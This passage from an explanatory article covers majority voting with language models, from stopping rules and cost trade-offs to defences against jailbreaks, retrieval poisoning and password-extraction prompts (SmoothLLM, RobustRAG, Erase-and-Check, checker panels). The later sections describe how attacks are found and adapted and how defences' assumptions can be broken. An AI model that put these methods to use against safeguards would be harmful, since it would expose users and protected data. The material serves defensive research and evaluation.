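*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the model usually gets some steps wrong. Two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places on a single row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again contained the full method, and each call produced one move.

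The models had an error rate near zero on most moves, but they got a few wrong more than half the time. This happened for OpenAI's o4-mini from n = 12, which takes only 168 moves, and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15, which takes 255. More votes didn't help with these moves because the votes kept converging on the same wrong answer. Once the software accepted a wrong position, later calls had no record of the earlier moves that could have exposed the mistake. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate didn't exceed 8% on any move.

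Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. The software samples the next move n times and accepts the answer if all n samples agree. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and the software discards any continuation that contradicts the moves it has already accepted. It then counts votes for the move in question until one answer leads by 3. Writing several moves can help because a wrong move may cause an obvious contradiction later. A hard move also tends to be easier when it follows a correct one in the same answer.

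With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, but it failed beyond n = 11 when it decided each move in isolation. The method can't recover when all the samples agree on the wrong move, because it then never looks ahead. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so a vote across models might also help, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test in which the model had to find the steps itself. GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and further calls voted on how to split it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers in the test and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The intermediate problems still had exact answers, however. Neither this test nor Checkers Jumping involved steps with many acceptable answers, such as writing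 a paragraph or deciding which customer to call first.

### Stopping early on a single question

Adaptive stopping also saves calls on ordinary questions. The simplest rule, which *EMS* (2026) applies to votes among several agents, ends the voting when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner. If nine agents can vote and the first five agree, the other four don't need to answer. The result is always the same as in a full vote, but the rule saves fewer than half of the calls.

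A rule that accepts a small risk of stopping too soon can save much more. After each sample, Komiyama and colleagues estimate the probability P that the current leader is the model's modal answer. They start from a prior, a mathematical description of how answers tend to be spread before any samples arrive, which leaves some room for answers that haven't appeared yet. If s different answers have appeared so far, the software calculates

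s × P / (1 − P)

and stops when this reaches a chosen threshold or when the number of samples reaches a maximum. If the first three samples agree, the basic formula gives about 37, meaning odds of 37 to 1 that their answer is the modal one.

Those odds depend on the prior, which assumes that most questions have a clear favourite. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, three matching samples will be the less common answer 23% of the time. But such close questions seem to be rare enough that stopping early loses little accuracy. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of 3 samples per question was as accurate as a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 was as accurate as a fixed 100. The number of tokens fell by less than the number of samples, because the rule stops soonest on easy questions, whose answers are short anyway. The rule also has the same accuracy ceiling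 as an ordinary vote, since it only finds the most common answer with fewer samples.

Stopping early can make a user wait longer, because the software has to check some answers before requesting any more. MAKER reduced this delay by drawing the first three samples for each step at the same time.

### Stopping with a guarantee

Some users may want a firm limit on the risk of stopping too soon. Ordinary statistical tests don't provide one if the software checks the votes after every sample, because each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real lead. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, designed a stopping rule that accounts for these repeated checks. Whenever it stops, the chance that it has picked something other than the modal answer is at most ε, which the user sets.

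The rule compares the leader's votes with the runner-up's, and also with those of all the remaining answers combined. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, *Certified Self-Consistency* gives the average number of samples as roughly

[2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²] × ln(1/ε)

With ε = 0.1, a question where the top two answers come up 70% and 20% of the time takes about 17 samples, and one where they come up 45% and 40% of the time takes about 1,600. Compared with a fixed budget of 100 samples, the rule would save about 83 samples on the first question and none on the second.

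The second comparison can also prevent the rule from stopping on questions that a vote gets right. In the earlier example of a right answer at 30% and ten wrong ones at 7% each, the right answer usually wins a vote. But the nine answers behind the runner-up total 63%, so the leader almost never passes the test. *CITE* (2026) avoids this by testing only whether an answer is more common than each of its rivals, though the user has to choose that answer in advance. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) removes the need to choose in advance but requires an answer with more than half of the probability. It uses a reward model to weight each new piece of evidence, so a poor reward model slows the test but doesn't invalidate its guarantee. It reports higher accuracy than *CITE* with fewer tokens.

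A stopping rule that guarantees a low risk of error can need more samples than a small budget allows. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) found that its certified rule never stopped early with a budget of 20 samples. For a 5% risk of error, its formula requires about 53 samples even if they all agree. The number is that high mostly because the rule is very cautious. For the same risk and a model that always gives the same answer, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's approximation gives about six samples.

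All these guarantees concern the modal answer, which may be wrong. They are easiest to obtain when every copy agrees, so a shared error such as the seahorse emoji would get a certificate almost immediately. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also train models to agree with themselves more often. This reduces the number of samples needed, but it can reinforce a modal answer whether it is right or wrong. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) points out that the guarantees may also not mean what they appear to mean if the samples aren't independent.

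### More votes or a better model?

The lead rule gives a way to compare the cost of extra votes with that of a better model. To reach a given error rate, the lead has to be roughly proportional to 1/ln(p/(1 − p)), and reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If one call costs c, the total cost is therefore proportional to

c / [(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))]

By this formula, a model with a 10% error rate is worth up to 22 times the price per call of one with a 40% error rate. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% is worth paying 2.6 times as much, and reducing it from 1% to 0.1% only 1.5 times. So a better model is most valuable when the current one is close to guessing, and the money is better spent on extra votes once it makes few mistakes. If the current model is usually wrong, no number of votes can substitute for a better one.

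Meyerson and colleagues' projections for the 20-disk puzzle fit this pattern. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect solution and the projected cost at October 2025 prices.

| Model | Error rate per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
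| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini, but it would need so many votes that the whole task would cost 12 times as much. The reasoning model o3-mini costs more than GPT-4.1 mini and would have brought no benefit, because it needs the same lead in votes. GPT-OSS-20B was the cheapest even though it made 16 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini, since its tokens cost an eighth as much. Meyerson and colleagues still chose GPT-4.1 mini because its service was more dependable.

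The projections assume that every step is equally hard. GPT-4.1 nano's average error rate is 36%, so it probably gets some steps wrong more than half of the time. If so, it couldn't finish the task however much was spent.

On exam questions, voting compares well with other ways of using several calls to the same model. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that it generally beat best-of-N, mixture-of-agents and repeated revision of one answer on MATH, AIME and GPQA, though some of the compute-heavy methods had only one run. When Komiyama and colleagues chose among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, a majority vote scored 85.4%, ahead of reward models and a language model as judge. A perfect selector would have scored 91.0%. On contest problems, however, Venkatraman and colleagues' repeated merging of answers beat voting with the same number of calls.

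In Althoubi's test on MATH-500, longer reasoning was a better use of tokens than voting, and at AIMO 3 a stronger model mattered more than any prompt change. For a hard question, it therefore usually makes sense to pay for a stronger model and longer reasoning first, then spend the rest of the budget on a few votes.

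## Voting as a defence against hostile input

The earlier votes used questions that nobody had designed to make a model fail. A public chatbot also gets messages from people who want it to reveal private data or help with something harmful. They can try many inputs and keep the one that works best, so the defender has to worry about the worst input instead of the average one.

### Random failures and repeatable failures

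In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), distinguished two problems in essays that were republished in 2019. Reliability amplification combines copies that sometimes fail at random into a group that fails less often. Security amplification makes it harder to find an input on which the group fails. Christiano's example is an argument clever enough to turn one copy against its task. The same argument would probably also turn the other copies that read it.

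A majority vote among three copies reduces a random failure rate of 1% to 0.03%, according to the formula for Condorcet's theorem. But if an attacker finds an input that defeats each copy 60% of the time, the attack wins 65% of those votes, and a larger group of copies fails even more often. The same model can have a low failure rate in tests on ordinary messages if such inputs are rare among them, but an attacker can choose to send only those inputs.

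Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. Reliability amplification assumes that failure is unlikely on every input. If failure is likely on a particular input, voting makes it even more likely. Shah also asked what would cause failures that don't depend on the input. In a language model, random sampling is one cause.

Even random failures are hard to outvote when there are many acceptable answers. In another of Christiano's examples, each copy picks at random from 100 possible answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Two copies rarely match, and when they do, they are as likely to match on the bad answer as on any particular good one. The group therefore still fails 1% of the time, however many copies vote.

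Christiano's remedy is to have three copies discuss the question, propose one answer each and vote on which proposals they approve of. If each copy fails 1% of the time, exactly one of the three proposals is bad about 3% of the time, and picking among them at random would still give a 1% failure rate. If the good copies recognise good proposals well enough to cut the chance of picking the bad one from a third to a tenth, the group fails about 0.3% of the time. This won't work if the failing copy is much more persuasive than the others.

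Christiano's main idea for security amplification was to split an input into small pieces so that no copy reads all of it, though he later added that this can't work on its own. Shah's summary of the essay describes a simpler option, which is to write a sub-question in many ways and choose one at random. If the wording is chosen separately for each copy, a failure that every copy would have repeated varies between copies, so a vote can reduce it. For example, if one wording in ten triggers the failure, a single copy fails 10% of the time and a majority of three copies fails 2.8% of the time.

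### Random changes to each copy of the prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are fluent text, such as a role-play. Others end in a string of odd characters that a program found by trial and error, typically using about 256,000 queries. Changing a tenth of the characters in such a string usually stops it from working.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that relies on hostile prompts often failing when some of their characters are changed. The software makes N copies of the incoming prompt, changes a share q of the characters in each, chosen at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge program marks each reply as harmful or not. The software takes a majority vote over the marks and returns a random reply from the majority. Because the vote counts only these marks, the replies themselves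 don't have to match.

The guarantee assumes that an attack fails if at least k characters of its string have changed, and always works otherwise. Let α be the probability that the random changes to one copy alter at least k of those characters. Condorcet's formula then gives the chance that the vote stops the attack, with α as the chance that each voter is right and ties counted in favour of the defence.

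In the tests on Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 were in the added string. Suppose such an attack stops working after five changes to that string. If the software changes 5% of the prompt, or eight characters, α is about 50%, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack 62% of the time. If it changes 10%, or 16 characters, α is 99% and the vote almost always stops the attack.

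Without a defence, this kind of attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models from 2023. When the software swapped random characters in more than six copies of the prompt, the rate fell below 1% on both models. Using two copies reduced it to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2, because the model had to comply with both for the attack to succeed.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a condition that covers any defence of this type. The vote stops the attack with probability at least 1 − ε if

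α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

where α is now simply the chance that the model refuses one altered copy. With ten copies and ε = 5%, the model has to refuse 89% of the altered copies. They call the bound tight, but the exact formula shows that 70% is enough. In both versions, extra copies help only if α is above one half.

The main weakness is the assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the sharp threshold with one based on how often real attacks succeed after a given number of changes, though its analysis covers only 7-billion-parameter models. This makes the guarantee more realistic for fragile strings but helps little with fluent text. A role-play keeps its meaning after a few typing errors, so α can be close to zero.

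The changes also make ordinary questions harder to read. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant, meant to avoid this loss, that returns the reply to the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, this variant would let attacks through, because if the model refuses every altered copy, the vote finds no jailbreak and the software returns the reply to the unaltered attack. Lin and colleagues use a safer rule, which answers the original prompt only if the model agreed to help with most of the altered copies.

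### Later tests of SmoothLLM

A demanding test of a defence uses adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with the defence in mind. Robey and colleagues tried one on SmoothLLM. Their attack program needs a smooth mathematical signal, which random character changes don't provide, so they attacked a smooth approximation of SmoothLLM and reused the resulting prompts on the real system. These prompts worked no better than ordinary attack prompts. This is only weak evidence of security, because the approximation may have been a poor match for the real defence.

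Rewriting a prompt should reduce performance on ordinary questions less than damaging it does. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) gives each copy of the model a paraphrase, summary or similar rewrite of the prompt and then takes a vote. Lin and colleagues combine the two approaches by damaging each copy of the prompt and then having a model rewrite it. The table shows their results on Vicuna, in percent. The adaptive attack is the fluent attack run directly against the defended system.

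| Defence | Odd-string attack succeeds | Fluent attack succeeds | Adaptive fluent attack succeeds | Ordinary instructions followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.2 | 98 | not applicable | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2 | 22 | 28 | 35.4 |
| Damage, then rewrite | 0 | 20 | 22 | 36.7 |

SmoothLLM roughly halved the success rate of the fluent attack, but it also roughly halved the share of ordinary instructions that Vicuna followed. The instruction-following test may exaggerate the loss on other requests, because it includes demands such as writing only in lowercase, which damage to the prompt can easily obscure.

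Adapting the attack to SmoothLLM raised its success rate on all four models tested, by 2 to 8 points. The success rates for the fluent attack are all even numbers, which suggests that only 50 prompts were used. If so, the 8-point rise on Vicuna comes from four prompts. The adaptation is also mild, since it reruns an existing attack program without a search for a flaw specific to the defence.

Lin and colleagues compared their own method with its rivals, and it did only slightly better than semantic smoothing. In the last two rows, a small trained network chose the type of rewrite for each prompt. Its training used jailbreak prompts, so it may do less well against unfamiliar attacks.

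Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found no benefit from smoothing defences against fluent jailbreaks. They collected 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models with 14 billion to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. The attacks weren't adapted to the defences. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence.

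On Microsoft's Phi-4, attacks succeeded 38% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% without it. Voting could cause such a rise if Phi-4 usually complied with some of the altered prompts, because the majority would then comply almost every time. But the rise could also be noise. Pratap and colleagues also tested a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. It flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, so it can't have protected any model, yet attacks on Phi-4 succeeded only 11% of the time in that condition. That is 13 points below the rate with no defence, so the 14-point rise is hard to attribute to SmoothLLM.

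### One document per copy

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before answering. An attacker can then influence the answer without using the chatbot, for instance by publishing a web page that the search will find. If all the documents go into one prompt, a poisoned page reaches every sample, so a vote over the samples gives no protection.

A system called RobustRAG uses an isolate-then-aggregate approach, which gives each copy of the model only one document and then combines the answers. A poisoned document can therefore control only one vote, whatever it contains.

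The guarantee comes from counting. Replacing a genuine document with a poisoned one can take a vote away from the leading answer and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. If an attacker can replace at most a documents, the leading answer is safe when

lead > 2a

Suppose that among ten copies, seven support the right answer, two support a wrong one and one gives no answer. The right answer leads by five, so it survives two poisoned documents but might not survive three. While the assumptions hold, this guarantee applies whatever the poisoned documents contain, so an adaptive attack can't get around it. It is much stronger than SmoothLLM's guarantee, which depends on how the attack is worded.

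The attacker's best strategy is therefore to break one of the defence's assumptions. Someone who can publish many pages might fill most of the ten search results, which would give the poisoned pages a majority. The copies must also be separate, because if one can write to a memory that the others read, a single document can again influence every vote.

The loss on ordinary questions depends on how the information is spread across the documents. If one document names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, no copy can work out where the founder was born. If only one document in ten contains the right answer, that answer gets one vote, and the software cannot tell the correct document from a single poisoned one. The method suits facts that many independent sources repeat.

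The guarantee also covers only the attacker's influence. If most of the genuine documents repeat the same mistake, voting will preserve it just as reliably as it would a correct answer.

### Encrypted prompt ensembles

The prompt ensembles described earlier have also been used to defend against small, deliberate changes to the input, such as a misspelling chosen to make a model misclassify a film review. *SecPE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines such an ensemble with encryption, and the "secure" in its term "secure prompt ensembling" refers mainly to privacy.

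The user attaches several prompt templates to a text, encrypts the results and sends them to a server. The server runs the model on the encrypted data without being able to read it, adds up each label's scores across the prompts, and returns the winning label, which only the user can decrypt. Finding the largest of many encrypted numbers is slow, so SecPE uses an approximate method that needs about ten rounds of comparison for 1,024 scores, while an earlier method needs about a thousand. The complete system takes 2.5% longer than encrypted inference with no ensemble.

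SecPE's encryption stops the server from reading the user's data, but it does not protect against hostile text, which the model still processes. Any resistance to hostile text comes from the ensemble, and SecPE offers no guarantee of it. Its tests show better robustness than the encrypted baseline and little loss on ordinary text. However, they use AdvGLUE, a fixed set of altered sentences that were not designed to defeat this ensemble.

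An ensemble probably gives less protection against an adaptive attacker, for two reasons. Every copy receives the same hostile text and only the template around it changes, so an attacker can look for a change that works with most templates. SecPE also adds scores instead of counting votes. If two prompts each score the right label 1 point higher and a third scores a wrong label 5 points higher, the wrong label wins by 3 points. One wrong copy can therefore outweigh two correct ones, which can't happen in a plain vote.

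### A majority or a veto?

A majority vote treats a single objection as a probable mistake. For safety checks, a developer might prefer a veto, where one objection is enough to refuse a request. The drawback is that false alarms add up. If ten independent checks each object to 2% of harmless requests, a veto wrongly blocks

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

of them. The table compares this with other thresholds, supposing that each check also detects a certain attack 40% of the time.

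| Objections needed out of ten | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 83% |
| 6 | about 1 in 80 million | 17% |

A simple majority is the worst choice here because each check misses the attack more often than it detects it. Requiring two objections stops nearly as many attacks as letting a single objection block a request, and it blocks only a tenth as many harmless requests. The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

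These figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes. As with the shared errors on ordinary questions, copies of one model will tend to miss the same attacks, so a veto would block fewer than 99.4%. They will also tend to raise false alarms about the same harmless requests, so a veto would block fewer of those too. If all ten checks always agreed, every threshold would give the same result as a single check.

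Erase-and-Check, a defence by Kumar and colleagues, deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. A single flagged version is enough for the software to refuse the request. If an attacker appends a string no longer than the limit to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the harmful request on its own. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch the attack at least as often as the filter catches the plain request.

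In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, this reduced the fluent attack's success rate from 98% to 6%, or to 12% when they adapted the attack. That was much better than any of the majority votes, but the share of ordinary instructions that Vicuna followed fell from 38.1% to 19.3%, about as far as with SmoothLLM. Erase-and-Check barely changed the average success rate of the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected, which was 13.2% with the defence and 13.3% without it. Deleting the end of a role-play rarely leaves a plainly harmful request for the filter to recognise.

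### A chatbot guarding a password

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, put the vote after the reply instead of before it. One model drafts a reply, and several checkers vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the software discards the draft and requests a new one. As with other kinds of checking, the drafts don't have to match, and a safe reply can get through even if most drafts are unsafe.

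In the main security test, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had a password in its instructions and was told never to reveal any part of it. Watts and Sokol found a message that got the chatbot to leak the password in 11 of 50 replies. They then added six checkers, also running on GPT-3.5, and sent the same message until the system had accepted 1,000 replies, 32 of which leaked the password.

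The drop from 22% to 3.2% overstates the benefit a little, because only 168 of the 1,137 drafts in this run (14.8%) leaked before checking. The 22% came from only 50 replies, so its difference from 14.8% could easily be chance. The checkers caught 136 of the 168 leaks (81%) and wrongly rejected only one of the 969 safe drafts, but each accepted reply cost about 11 times as much as an unchecked one.

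Watts and Sokol say that a reply needed four approvals out of six, but their figures fit a threshold of three better. The checkers' measured approval rates were 18% for leaking replies and 95% for safe ones. From these rates, Watts and Sokol's simpler formula predicts 0.35% leaks with a threshold of four and 2.2% with a threshold of three, and they report 2.2%. If the software required only three approvals, a stricter threshold would probably have stopped more leaks.

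Another experiment tested resistance to pressure from the user. After GPT-4o mini solved an algebra problem, the user insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so the user's insistence couldn't influence them directly. In the password test, the checkers read the hostile message along with the reply, so an attacker could try to mislead them too.

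Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checkers grows, if the reply that checkers approve most often is safe. For the password task, they project a leak rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. That projection relies on the approval rates of just 11 leaked replies to one message. If another message produces a leak that checkers approve more often than any safe reply, a larger panel with a stricter threshold will favour the leak. Nobody tried to attack the checkers in this experiment, but an attacker who knew about them would have good reason to look for such a message.
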